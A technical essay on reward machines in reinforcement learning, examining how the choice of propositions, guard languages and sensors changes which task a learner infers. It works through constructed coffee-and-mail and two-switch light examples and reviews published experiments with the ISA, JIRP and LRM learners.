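Adding one proposition can save many states. Suppose button A raises a tally by one, button B lowers it by one, the tally stays between −10 and 10, and the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever a press leaves the tally at zero. If the propositions record only which button the agent pressed, the machine needs 21 states, one for each value of the tally. (If the agent presses B three times, the third press gives a reward only if the tally started at 3. The same argument separates every other pair of tallies.) If we add the proposition "tally is zero", read from the raw state, one state is enough. Without the limits of −10 and 10, one state is still enough with this proposition, but no finite machine can do the task from the button labels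 alone, although the rewards can be computed from them. This follows from the argument Malkin uses to prove that the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s has infinitely many equivalence classes.

If neither labelling refines the other, either may need fewer states. For example, neither "tally is zero" alone nor the pair of button propositions determines the other, and the tally labelling needs one state while the button labelling needs 21.

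Circuit designers worked on a similar problem before reward machines. *The Simplification of Sequential Machines with Input Restrictions* (Kim and Newborn, 1972) gives a procedure for simplifying a machine that never receives certain input sequences because its input comes from another machine. For a reward machine, the environment and the labelling function together supply the input.

In this setting, counting classes no longer tells us how many states the task needs. For example, an agent in a pit might see bare floor and earn nothing for the rest of the episode. A history that ends in the pit can share a machine state with histories that have coffee or with histories that don't, because nothing that can still happen would reveal a difference. But histories with coffee cannot share a state with histories without it. The learner therefore has to choose which histories to merge, and there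 can be several smallest machines.

### Propositions that summarise the past

The refinement argument also applies to propositions that depend on earlier steps. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (Christoffersen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a proposition as any yes-or-no function of the whole history of states and actions, such as "the agent has at some point reached the top right corner". It also describes an agent that has to pick up keys before it can get through a locked door. Given a proposition "has keys", a policy with no other memory can go to the keys while the proposition is false and to the door once it is true.

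Suppose a reward machine gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it goes through the door after picking up the keys. With "at keys" and "at door", the machine needs one state for not having the keys and another for having them. With "has keys" instead of "at keys", it needs only one state, and gives the reward when "at door ∧ has keys" is true. If the simulator's inventory lists the keys, "has keys" is memoryless, as in the inventory case. If nothing in the raw state records whether the agent has the keys, the labelling function has to store this instead of the machine.

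Any task that gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise has a one-state machine, however complicated its conditions are, if the designer includes a proposition "the task has just been completed" that is true exactly when the reward is due. In the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and colleagues, "ate a cookie" is such a proposition, and it is memoryless.

The total amount of memory has a lower limit, which follows from the first half of the invariance proof. Suppose the labelling function is itself a finite machine with m states, and the reward machine that reads its labels has n. Running the two together gives a machine that reads raw steps and has at most m · n states. It must have at least N, so

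m · n ≥ N.

For the keys, N is 2, and the designer can put the two states in either the reward machine or the detector. For a task that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent was at the coffee machine exactly ten steps earlier, N is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because the task requires storing ten yes-or-no answers. (This adapts an example from Malkin, in which an automaton checks the n-th symbol from the end of a string.) With the proposition "at the coffee machine ten steps ago", the reward machine needs only one state, but the proposition's detector needs at least 1,024. A learner that counts only the reward machine's states leaves out the detector's.

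Engineers have used this transfer of memory to make learning practical. Aarts, Heidarian and Vaandrager report in *A Theory of History Dependent Abstractions for Learning Interface Automata* that the best methods of the time could handle about 10,000 states. They place a component with its own memory, called a mapper, between the learner and the software under study. In a login system, for example, the mapper can reduce a vast number of possible passwords to "temporary password" and "new password", and keep track of which password each term refers to as the session goes on. With an earlier version of this approach, Aarts and other colleagues learned a model of part of SIP, a protocol for internet calls. The model had 29 states, 3,741 transitions and 17 variables, but would have had an astronomical number of states if written out as an ordinary state machine.

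Choosing such propositions requires knowledge of the task. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that "has keys" looks obvious only because they invented the reward, and that in general it is unclear which propositions to add. The choice is also hard because the number of candidates grows doubly exponentially with the length of the episode. Their method learns an automaton and uses its state to summarise the history.

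### Labellings that leave out too much

As with the good and bad coffee machines in Office World, if a labelling is insufficient, no machine is correct for the task, however many states it has. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the propositions are well chosen but the sensors are wrong. The workspace has two rows of five squares. The coffee is on the second square of the top row, the office is on the fourth square of the bottom row, and there are obstacles on the two squares to the left of the office. The task is to bring coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. The faulty detectors report an obstacle at the coffee square and a second office directly above the real one.

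An agent that walks along the top row through the coffee square and then steps down into the office earns a reward of 1 on arrival. The detectors give the labels { }, {coffee, obstacle}, { }, {office}, {office}. The intended machine treats the false obstacle as a failure and gives no reward. Verginis and colleagues conclude that no other machine over these labels would be correct either. An example that is not in their paper shows why, if an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. A second agent takes the same route but walks into the wall above the square falsely labelled office instead of stepping down. It gets the same labels but a reward of 0, so no machine over these labels can reward both agents correctly.

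Until the traces contain such a pair, at least one machine, the prefix tree, will fit them. A learner can therefore keep returning larger machines with no sign that the vocabulary is the problem.

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the labelling can also affect whether a machine is perfect, meaning that it predicts as well as the whole history would allow. The paper includes a theorem that if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs (probability distributions over raw states), a perfect machine exists under some labelling. The theorem does not identify the labelling or limit the machine's size.

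Krug and Neider avoid the problem by removing the labelling function. The guards of their symbolic reward machines are formulas about the raw state, such as conditions on the agent's coordinates. If every raw sequence is possible, the invariance result implies that this change saves no states compared with any sufficient labelling. It does remove the need to find a sufficient labelling first, although the language of the guards still limits which distinctions a machine can make.

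### How much of the thesis holds for state counts

If a learner counts states and allows any guard, and the propositions are memoryless and no sequences are excluded, changing the vocabulary cannot reorder the tasks that both vocabularies can express, because each task keeps its number of states. The change can still affect the result by adding or removing candidates. For example, the task that accepts coffee only from the west machine is not a candidate with "coffee" and "office", but becomes one with "west", "east" and "office". It has two states, the same as the intended task. If the agent has only ever used the west machine, its traces fit both tasks, and the learner's tie-breaking rule decides between them.

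The vocabulary has more influence on the state count when some sequences are excluded or when propositions depend on history. Each added proposition can then lower the count for some tasks and leave it unchanged for others. For example, "has keys" reduces the task with the keys and the door to one state, but a task that requires pressing a switch before going through the door still needs two. The vocabulary therefore acts as a prior even for a learner that counts only states, and it favours tasks whose progress the raw state or the designer's detectors already record.

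A proposition that only shortens guards, as "coffee" does when it replaces "west" and "east", makes a reward machine simpler only if the learner measures simplicity by counting literals, rules or bits.

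## How can an intended and an unintended task trade places in simplicity?

Two tasks can trade places in size when both fit the recorded episodes and a change of vocabulary makes one task's machine smaller and the other's larger. Two constructed examples, neither from a published experiment, show how this happens. The change alters the number of states each task needs in the coffee-and-mail example, but only the length of the guards in the light-switch example.

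### Coffee or mail

A robot works in a building with a coffee machine, a mailroom, an office and some bare corridors. The raw state holds the robot's place and two flags, has-coffee and has-mail. Arriving at the coffee machine makes has-coffee true, arriving at the mailroom makes has-mail true, and both flags then stay true until the episode ends. Consider two tasks:

- Task A pays 1 for reaching the office after the coffee machine.
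- Task B pays 1 for reaching the office after the mailroom.

Every other step pays 0, and the payment ends the episode. The designer wants coffee, so task A is the intended one.

The training building has one-way doors. From the starting corridor, the robot can either go straight to the office, where it is stuck until time runs out, or get there through the coffee machine's room, the mailroom and a second corridor. Of these two possible routes, one succeeds and the other fails. Both tasks give the same rewards on each route, so further training in this building cannot distinguish the tasks.

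Suppose the designer can choose between two sets of sensors. The cup-sensor robot has a sensor in its cup holder and beacons in the mailroom and the office, so its vocabulary is {office, has-coffee, at-mailroom}. The tray-sensor robot has a sensor in its mail tray and beacons at the coffee machine and the office, so its vocabulary is {office, at-machine, has-mail}. All these propositions are memoryless, and each vocabulary is sufficient for both tasks.

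| Episode | Place | Cup-sensor label | Tray-sensor label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | corridor | { } | { } | 0 |
| | coffee machine | {has-coffee} | {at-machine} | 0 |
| | mailroom | {has-coffee, at-mailroom} | {has-mail} | 0 |
| | corridor | {has-coffee} | {has-mail} | 0 |
| | office | {has-coffee, office} | {has-mail, office} | 1 |
| Failure | corridor | { } | { } | 0 |
| | office | {office} | {office} | 0 |

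A smallest-first learner begins with machines that have one non-terminal state. All such a machine can do is pay and stop when some guard holds. For the cup-sensor robot, the guard has to hold at {has-coffee, office} and fail at the other labels in the table. A conjunction that holds there can contain only the literals office, has-coffee and ¬at-mailroom. Without "office", it would also hold at {has-coffee} in the corridor. Without "has-coffee", it would also hold at {office} in the failed episode. The shortest guard that fits is therefore office ∧ has-coffee, which is task A. (Adding ¬at-mailroom makes no difference, since the robot cannot be in two places at once.)

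Task B has no one-state machine over this vocabulary. A robot that goes straight from the coffee machine to the office and one that visits the mailroom on the way both arrive with the label {has-coffee, office}, but task B rewards only the second. The machine for B needs a second state to record the mailroom visit. It enters that state on "at-mailroom" and then gives the reward on "office".

The same argument gives the opposite result for the tray-sensor robot. The guard can contain only office, has-mail and ¬at-machine. It needs office to exclude the second corridor and has-mail to exclude the failed episode, so the learner returns office ∧ has-mail, which is task B. Task A now needs two states, because only the reward machine's state can record the visit to the coffee machine.

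In deployment, the doors open both ways. Suppose a robot goes from the corridor to the mailroom and then to the office without coffee. The cup-sensor labels are { }, {at-mailroom}, {office}, and the learned cup-sensor machine correctly gives a reward of 0. The tray-sensor labels are { }, {has-mail}, {has-mail, office}, and the learned tray-sensor machine gives a reward of 1. If the robot brings coffee but no mail, the cup-sensor machine gives 1 and the tray-sensor machine gives 0. An agent trained on the tray-sensor machine would skip the coffee and bring the mail.

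The full-table code quantifies this preference. For the cup-sensor robot, task A's smallest machine has one row of eight labels and two possible next states, which takes 8 bits. Task B's has two rows and three possible next states, which takes about 25 bits. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit therefore gives A's machine about 170,000 times the weight of B's. With the tray sensor, B has the same advantage over A.

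A learner that compares rewards step by step, as JIRP does, must match every zero in the table. ISA checks only the state in which a trace ends, and its automaton cannot leave the accepting state. From the cup-sensor traces, ISA could first return the single-literal guard "has-coffee", which makes the automaton accept at the coffee machine, so it is still accepting at the office. ISA would then correct this mistake because, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe it, it records a counterexample whenever its automaton accepts before the task is complete. The next visit to the coffee machine would rule out "has-coffee", a later visit to the mailroom would rule out "at-mailroom", and office ∧ has-coffee would be the shortest guard left.

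### Vocabularies under which the two tasks tie

A designer could also supply all three places and no flags, or all five propositions. The table gives the numbers of non-terminal states and rules, counting one rule for each edge and one for each literal, as ILASP does.

| Vocabulary | Task A | Task B | Smaller task |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, has-coffee, at-mailroom | 1 state, 3 rules | 2 states, 4 rules | A |
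| office, at-machine, has-mail | 2 states, 4 rules | 1 state, 3 rules | B |
| office, at-machine, at-mailroom | 2 states, 4 rules | 2 states, 4 rules | tie |
| all five propositions | 1 state, 3 rules | 1 state, 3 rules | tie |

With only the three places as propositions, the office has the same label in both episodes, so each task needs two states. The two machines differ only in whether "at-machine" or "at-mailroom" leads to the second state. With all five propositions, each task needs only one state, with the guards office ∧ has-coffee and office ∧ has-mail. Consistent with the refinement result, neither task needs more states with five propositions than with fewer. The tasks tie in both cases, so the solver's search order decides which one the robot learns.

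The corridor squares matter to the three-place tie because their labels are empty. ISA's main experiments removed empty labels from the traces, which would leave {at-machine}, {at-mailroom}, {office} for the success and {office} for the failure. A machine with only three rules, smaller than A or B, would then fit. It moves to a second state on any label and gives reward for the office after that. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues excluded such machines by banning edges without a guard when the traces are stripped of empty labels. They also banned guards made up only of negated propositions, assuming that no subgoal consists only of something not happening. With both bans, A and B tie again. Like the vocabulary, the bans are part of the learner's prior, since they decide which tasks are candidates.

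The episodes also fit a third task, which rewards reaching the office after visiting both the coffee machine and the mailroom, in either order. It is not the smallest task in any row of the table. It needs two non-terminal states with either robot's sensors and four with the propositions for the three places. With all five propositions it needs only one, but its guard has a third literal. A designer who wanted this task could shorten the guard by adding a proposition "has both", but would first have to know that this was the task.

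Both places and flags appear in real vocabularies. Office World's propositions are all places. The labelling functions in *ARM-FM* include tests of whether the agent is carrying a key, a ball or a box, and some also test for a color, such as a yellow key. These propositions act as flags while the agent holds the object. A designer may well choose between a place and a flag based on what is easy to read from the simulator, without considering which tasks the choice favors.

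The flags can reduce the number of states a machine needs because, in this environment, the places the robot has already visited determine their values. The machines "office ∧ has-coffee" and "at-machine, then office" would disagree only if the robot visited the coffee machine and then reached the office with has-coffee false, which never happens. Xu and colleagues point out this kind of harmless difference.

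Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider adding to Office World a proposition g that is true when the agent has achieved the goal. The automaton then needs only a single edge with the guard g, as with "the task has just been completed". They count this automaton as too general because it leaves out coffee and the office, and suggest giving the learner impossible traces, such as one that consists only of {g}, as negative examples. The tray-sensor robot has a worse problem, because office ∧ has-mail rewards the wrong deliveries even with perfect detectors, whereas the automaton with g still rewards correctly as long as the detector for g works.

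### A light with two switches

In the second example, the two vocabularies carry the same information. A staircase light has one switch downstairs and one upstairs, and it is on when exactly one of them is up. Let p mean "the downstairs switch is up", t "the upstairs switch is up" and q "the light is on". Then q = p XOR t, where XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It follows that p = q XOR t.

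The designer wants a robot to turn on the light, so the intended task is "reach q", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when q is true. The unintended task is "reach p", which does the same when p is true. The upstairs switch stays down throughout training, so t is always false and the two tasks give the same reward.

| Downstairs switch (p) | Upstairs switch (t) | Light (q) | Reach p | Reach q | Seen in training |
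|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | 0 | 0 | yes |
| up | down | on | 1 | 1 | yes |
| down | up | on | 0 | 1 | no |
| up | up | off | 1 | 0 | no |

If the robot has a sensor on each switch, its vocabulary is {p, t}, and the training labels are { } with reward 0 and {p} with reward 1. The only one-literal guard that fits is p. If someone later leaves the upstairs switch up, a robot trained on this machine will raise the downstairs switch and turn the light off. If a light sensor replaces the downstairs switch sensor, the vocabulary is {q, t}, and the only one-literal guard that fits is q.

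| Task | Guard over {p, t} | Guard over {q, t} |
|---|---|---|
| Reach p | p (1 literal) | (q ∧ ¬t) ∨ (¬q ∧ t) (4 literals) |
| Reach q | (p ∧ ¬t) ∨ (¬p ∧ t) (4 literals) | q (1 literal) |

Every machine in this table has one non-terminal state. Each vocabulary determines the other, so no task can need more states under one than under the other, whatever sequences the environment excludes. The pair p and q resembles "green" and the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which agree on everything examined so far and can each be defined using the other.

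A learner that counts only states treats these two tasks as equally simple under either vocabulary, and so does one that lists transitions label by label. Over {p, t}, "reach p" gives reward at the labels {p} and {p, t}, and "reach q" gives reward at {p} and {t}, so each list has two entries. JIRP works with labels in this way. The guards in its paper are drawn as formulas, but its authors told Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that the formulas only simplify the diagrams.

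The reversal in size therefore depends on writing guards as conjunctions. A conjunction that leaves out a proposition covers several labels, so the guard p covers both {p} and {p, t} because it does not mention t. No single conjunction covers only {p} and {t}, for the same reason that none covered the coffee and mail squares without also covering bare squares.

### When the limit on guards excludes a task

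With a cap κ on the number of edges between two states, this difference in length can make a task inexpressible. When κ = 1, each pair of states has one conjunctive guard. Suppose that any of the four labels can come first in an episode. For "reach q" over {p, t}, both {p} and {t} must lead directly from the initial state to the accepting state, but any single conjunction that covers both also covers { }. Adding states does not help, because the machine has to give the reward on the same step. "Reach q" is therefore inexpressible over {p, t}, and by the same argument "reach p" is inexpressible over {q, t}.

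ISA's main experiments all used κ = 1. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that this rules out any task that needs an "or" on an edge to the accepting state, such as observing coffee or mail. An "or" earlier in the task requires only an extra state, as in bringing coffee or mail to the office.

Raising the cap would restore the missing task, but it would make learning much slower. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues raised the cap, κ, from 1 to 2, the average time spent learning automata for the coffee-and-mail delivery task rose from about 19 seconds to about 2,250 seconds, and only 15 of 20 runs finished. For the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, only one run finished.

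With κ = 1 and the vocabulary {p, t}, more data would not lead ISA to the intended task. Suppose the robot has seen the light on with only the downstairs switch up, on with only the upstairs switch up, and off with both down, each as the first label of an episode. No automaton with κ = 1 fits all three traces, so ISA would keep adding states until it ran out of time. The labelling is sufficient, but the limit on guards has the same effect as insufficient labelling.

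### More switches

The gap in length grows quickly with the number of switches. Suppose k switches control the light, with propositions p₁ to pₖ, and the light is on when an odd number of switches are up. The proposition q is then the *parity* of p₁ to pₖ. In training, every switch except the first stays down, so q always agrees with p₁.

With a sensor on every switch, "reach p₁" takes one literal and "reach q" takes k · 2^(k−1). For three switches, the guard for "reach q" is

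(p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ ¬p₃) ∨ (¬p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ ¬p₃) ∨ (¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ p₃) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃),

which has 4 conjunctions of 3 literals, or 12 literals in all. For ten switches it has 512 conjunctions and 5,120 literals. If the light sensor replaces the sensor on the first switch, the lengths swap, because p₁ is the parity of q and the other switches.

The guard cannot be written as a shorter "or" of conjunctions. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) gives a short proof for the mirror-image form, an "and" of "or" clauses, and the same idea works here. Flipping any one switch changes the parity. If a conjunction left out a switch, flipping that switch would change the light but not the conjunction, so the guard would be wrong in one of the two positions. Each conjunction therefore mentions all k switches and covers exactly one label. There are 2^(k−1) labels with an odd number of switches up, so the guard needs that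 many conjunctions. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that there are at least 2^(k−1) conjunctions and that each has exactly k literals.

These lengths also determine how much evidence the learner needs. With switch sensors, a learner that minimizes literals returns "reach q" only after it has seen all 2^k labels. To see why, suppose one label is missing from the data:

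- If the missing label has an odd number of switches up, the learner can drop the conjunction that covers it and save k literals.
- If the missing label has an even number of switches up, the learner can take a conjunction for a label that differs from it in one switch and leave that switch out. The shorter conjunction covers the missing label too, but no recorded reward contradicts it.

In both cases, a guard shorter than the correct one fits the data. With ten switches, the learner needs to see all 1,024 labels. When the light sensor replaces the first switch sensor, the learner returns "reach q" after seeing two labels, one with the light off and one with it on.

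The exponential length comes partly from the flat form of the guards. If guards can nest "and" and "or" freely, parity can be written much more briefly. Wesonga splits the inputs in half, finds the parity of each half and combines the results, which gives nested formulas of size at most 5k² for k inputs. But if guards can have only a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or", their size still grows faster than any polynomial in k. In a language with XOR as a basic connective, a guard would need to mention each switch only once. The designer's choice of connectives can therefore matter as much as the choice of propositions.

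### Episodes that fit both tasks

Each reversal needs training episodes that fit both tasks and a vocabulary that gives the unintended task a smaller machine than the intended one, by the learner's size measure. The episodes fit both tasks because of the one-way doors in the coffee-and-mail example and the unused upstairs switch in the light example. The unintended task's machine is smaller because the vocabulary includes the mail flag in the first example and the switch sensors in the second. If an episode ruled out the unintended task, an exact learner would have to reject it, however small its machine was.

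Ambiguous training is a familiar cause of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Reach the coin" and "reach the old location" both fitted the training episodes, just as "reach q" and "reach p" do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce this result. Neither source concerns the choice of propositions for a reward machine, so they support only the part of the argument about data.

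One well-chosen episode is enough to distinguish task A from task B. If a training building lets the robot reach the office with mail and no coffee, doing so earns a reward of 0, which rules out task B under every vocabulary in the coffee-and-mail table. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues say that in grid worlds without dead ends, a designer who knows the target automaton needs at most one hand-made grid for each path to the accepting state. They preferred random grids to reduce the influence of their own knowledge of the target automaton.

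Random grids may not include the case that matters. In one of their sets, coffee and the office never shared a square in the first 10 grids but did in at least one of the first 50, so the learner had a reason to add the direct edge from the start to success only with the larger set. In the coffee-and-mail example, random buildings would help only if at least one let the robot collect one item without the other.

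*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training on random environments with training on environments chosen for high *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could get. In randomly generated grid worlds, agents trained on random environments showed goal misgeneralization. Methods that selected for high regret were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that theory recommends. An agent that delivers only mail would have high regret in a building that gives no reward for mail without coffee, so these methods would tend to select that building if it were available. The paper does not test reward-machine learners, so whether these methods would help them is still an open question.

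Contradictory episodes may not be enough to rule out the unintended task if the learner allows for noise. The learner of Parac and colleagues, which accepts uncertain labels, scores each candidate by its length plus a penalty for every example it fails to cover, and searches for the lowest score. Suppose length means the number of literals in the guards, and the switch-sensor robot can use guards with "or". "Reach p" then has length 1 and "reach q" has length 4, so "reach p" scores lower as long as the examples that contradict it have a total penalty below 3. If the robot's sensors are unreliable and each example has a small penalty, the unintended task can keep its advantage even after the robot has seen the light go off.

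## What happens to the learned machine when the supplied vocabulary is changed?

A designer can leave out a proposition the task needs, add propositions it doesn't need, or supply the right propositions with inaccurate detectors. Any of these can change which machine a learner returns, often with no sign that the vocabulary is the cause.

### A missing proposition

The robot should deliver coffee only from the west machine. If a single proposition, "coffee", covers both machines, two four-step episodes have the same labels but different rewards.

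| Step | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Label in both | Machine state in both | Reward in 1 | Reward in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor | corridor | { } | u₀ → a | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | west machine | east machine | {coffee} | a → b | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | corridor | corridor | { } | b → c | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | office | office | {office} | c → d | 1 | 0 |

Here a, b, c and d stand for any of the machine's states, and some may be the same state. At step 4 the machine would have to output both 1 and 0 for {office} in state c. Adding states can't help, because identical label sequences always lead to the same state.

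Learners handle this contradiction differently. JIRP keeps adding states, as shown earlier, and LRM averages the two rewards. ISA would also add states until it reached the two-hour limit that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues set for each search.

Prob-IRM, the learner that Parac and colleagues built for unreliable labels, would return an answer. It may leave a trace unexplained at a price, and the price depends on how large a share the trace makes up of its own class (successes, dead ends or unfinished episodes). In the example, every success has the labels {coffee} and {office}, while the failures also include episodes that never reached the office. Contradicting the successes would therefore cost more, and Prob-IRM would probably settle on a machine that rewards coffee from either source. That machine looks perfectly reasonable, and it encodes the wrong task. (Parac and colleagues didn't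 run this case. The prediction follows from their scoring rule.)

### A button and an unseen force

A vocabulary can be rich enough to express a correct reward machine and still cause a learner to miss it. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a case where this happens to their own method, LRM. An agent earns a reward for eating a cookie, but an invisible force pulls it down, so it usually moves down when it tries to move up. Pressing a button turns the force off, and pressing it again turns the force back on. The best policy is to press the button once and then go to the cookie.

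The vocabulary has two propositions, "pressed the button" and "ate the cookie". These are enough for a perfect machine with two states, "force on" and "force off", where each press switches between them. But LRM may not find this machine, because its objective counts which labels can follow each label and ignores how often they do. The force makes the cookie hard but not impossible to reach, so after an empty label, the next label can be empty, {pressed the button} or {ate the cookie}, whether the force is on or off. Such a step adds log 3 to the score with either one state or two, so the objective doesn't favor the two-state machine.

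Adding the proposition "slipped", which is true when the agent chose up and moved down, would change this. The labelling function could compute it from the action and the observations before and after it. Suppose the agent never slips once the force is off. Four labels can then follow an empty label in a one-state machine, but only three can follow it in the "force off" state of a two-state machine, so that step's contribution falls from log 4 to log 3. LRM would then favor the machine that remembers the button. The paper does not suggest this proposition, and a designer would have to suspect the force to think of it.

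LRM would still have a problem even if it found the right machine. To save data, it reuses an experience collected in one machine state to train the policy of another, provided the resulting label is possible there. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that in this environment, experiences collected with the force on would pass this check, so LRM would wrongly use them to train the policy for when the force is off.

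### Irrelevant propositions that fit by chance

Suppose the vocabulary contains everything the task needs, plus 50 propositions the task doesn't need. Each of the 50 describes something about the day, such as whether it is raining or whether the elevator works. Their values are independent, equally likely to be true or false, and fixed for the whole episode. The robot has recorded six episodes that end at the office, three with coffee and a reward of 1, and three without coffee and a reward of 0.

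A literal such as "raining" or "not raining" separates the successes from the failures if it is true in all three successes and false in all three failures. A given literal does so with probability 1/2⁶. There are 100 literals, so the expected number that separate the episodes by chance is

2 · 50 / 2⁶ ≈ 1.6,

and the probability of at least one is about 80%. If "raining" is one of them, the guard office ∧ raining gives the right reward in all six episodes with a single non-terminal state. The intended machine needs a second state to remember the coffee. A learner that minimises states would return the rain machine, and the agent would learn to visit the office on wet days.

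With 20 episodes, the expected number of single literals that separate successes from failures by chance falls to 2 · 50 / 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Longer guards matter more with six episodes, which about 32 of the 4,900 conjunctions of two irrelevant literals separate. With 20 episodes, they raise the expected number only slightly. If those episodes split evenly into successes and failures, the expected number of separating conjunctions of any length is below 0.001. In the formula for single literals, one more episode is enough to offset a doubling of the number of irrelevant propositions. On this calculation, surplus propositions of this kind are a danger almost only in small samples.

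That conclusion depends on guards being conjunctions. JIRP treats each complete label as a separate letter, and 50 coins have 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, so nearly every day has its own pattern. A machine with one state can then list the labels that earned a reward at the office and reward exactly those. This works as well for 20 episodes as for six. Only two days with the same pattern but different rewards could refute the list, and the robot would need about 40 million episodes for an even chance that any two days shared a pattern. Until the list is refuted, the smallest consistent machine is a lookup table with no useful rule for a new day. Irrelevant propositions didn't change the number of states a *task* needs in the earlier discussion, but they can reduce the number needed to fit a *sample*, which is all a learner has.

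LRM also works with whole labels. According to Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, it compiles its list of symbols from the traces, and if coffee and the office occur on the same square, it records the pair as one new symbol unrelated to either. They warn that this makes a learned machine hard to reuse where different combinations of propositions occur. ISA keeps the propositions separate and learns the conjunctions, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues expect this approach to generalise better.

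### Propositions that always agree

The coin calculation assumes that the irrelevant propositions vary independently of the relevant ones. This assumption fails if the office is the only room with a carpet and the vocabulary includes both "office" and "carpet". Replacing "office" with "carpet" in every guard of any machine that fits the data produces a machine of the same size that gives the same reward at every recorded step. Each further episode from that building multiplies the probability of both machines by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. As with the light with two switches, distinguishing the machines requires a different environment, for example one with carpet in a corridor.

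If the two propositions occasionally disagree, more data do help, but slowly. If they differ in 1% of episodes, the robot has an 82% chance of seeing no difference in 20 episodes, and it would need 459 episodes to bring that chance below 1%.

Parac and colleagues discuss a related case, also found in ISA, in which the robot can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine, so the smallest machine leaves out the coffee step. They observe that faulty sensors may accidentally help, because a false "office" reading early in an episode, without success, is evidence against the machine that ignores coffee. They credit Hasanbeig and colleagues with a more deliberate remedy, which is to generate label sequences that the machine would accept but the environment can't produce, and use them as negative examples. Someone has to choose a maximum length for these sequences that suits the task.

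### Experiments with larger and smaller vocabularies

The closest to a direct test is a comparison by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues in Office World. They gave ISA either all eight propositions or only those relevant to the task, and trained on 50 random grids. The table shows averages over 20 runs. "Traces" means the number of examples used to learn the final automaton.

| Task | Time, all eight | Time, relevant only | Traces, all eight | Traces, relevant only |
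|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.4 s | 0.3 s | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Coffee and mail | 18.9 s | 1.5 s | 29.0 | 16.1 |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | 163.2 s | 9.2 s | 54.9 | 30.9 |

The extra propositions made learning up to 18 times slower and nearly doubled the number of traces needed for the two harder tasks. But the agents' learning curves were very similar with and without them, so they did no lasting harm to performance. This is probably because ISA learns again from each counterexample, which means an accidental fit lasts only until the agent encounters an exception.

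The comparison is weak evidence about whether the vocabulary determines which of several candidate tasks the learner infers, because each run collected its own traces and the grids were varied enough to expose most mistakes. None of the three papers discussed in this section swaps one sufficient vocabulary for another while keeping the task and the recorded episodes fixed. Such an experiment would take little effort. One could record raw states and rewards once, label them in two ways, run the same learner on both sets of labels, and compare the resulting machines on episodes that distinguish the candidate tasks.

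A second comparison kept the propositions but removed information from the traces. ISA normally deletes empty labels and collapses repeated ones, which shortened the average trace in the coffee task from 58 labels to about three. Without this compression, learning the coffee-and-mail automaton took over two and a half hours instead of 19 seconds, and every run of the four-location task timed out. Where both versions finished, they produced similar automata, because none of these tasks depends on how long anything lasts.

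Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also varied κ, the limit on edges between two states, in a version of the coffee-or-mail task where the agent has to avoid decorations. As in the earlier example, the minimal automaton needs one more state when κ = 1 (five) than when κ = 2 (four). The plain coffee task needs four states either way, so its automaton is smaller only when κ = 1. If a learner's data fitted both tasks, size would be a reason to choose coffee alone only under that limit. Changing κ made little difference to how hard the coffee-or-mail task was to learn, which took about a second and 11 or 12 traces in both cases.

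### Guards that refer to objects

First-order reward machines change the guard language more radically. Their guards can use a variable, as in "there is a coffee machine x, and the agent is at x", whereas a propositional vocabulary needs a separate name for each fact, such as "at machine 1" and "at machine 2". Krug and Neider remark that first-order machines often need fewer states, which makes sense if the propositional machines they are compared with have restricted guards.

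For example, suppose a building has ten coffee machines, each with its own proposition, and the task is to collect coffee from any of them and then go to the office. If each edge's guard must be a single conjunction, and the agent also passes through corridors where no proposition is true, the propositional reward machine needs a separate "has coffee" state for each coffee machine, for the same reason that coffee and mail needed separate states earlier. The first-order reward machine needs only one such state. So does a propositional one that can join the ten alternatives with "or", but its guard is longer. With a new proposition, "at a coffee machine", a propositional reward machine would match the first-order one in both number of states and guard length.

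The variable in a first-order guard still has an advantage if someone installs an eleventh coffee machine, because the guard already covers it, while a guard that lists ten propositions does not. The designer still has to supply the predicate "is a coffee machine", so guards in this language are shorter for tasks that treat all coffee machines alike. A task that accepts coffee only from the third machine needs a longer guard to single that machine out.

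Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list first-order guards as future work. They expect such guards to allow counting without an arbitrary number of edges, and note that ILASP, the rule learner inside ISA, can already learn first-order rules.

### Propositions that the sensors misread

Even when a vocabulary contains the right propositions, the sensors that detect them can make mistakes. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is 99% accurate whether or not coffee is present. Only two of the 108 squares in their example have coffee, so the sensor can give a false alarm on the other 106. By Bayes' rule, when the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is 65%.

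A learner that assumes such readings are correct can run into the contradiction from the start of this section even when no proposition is missing. If the sensor misses the coffee in a successful delivery, the compressed trace is {office} with a success. A visit to the office without coffee gives the same trace without a success, so no automaton fits both.

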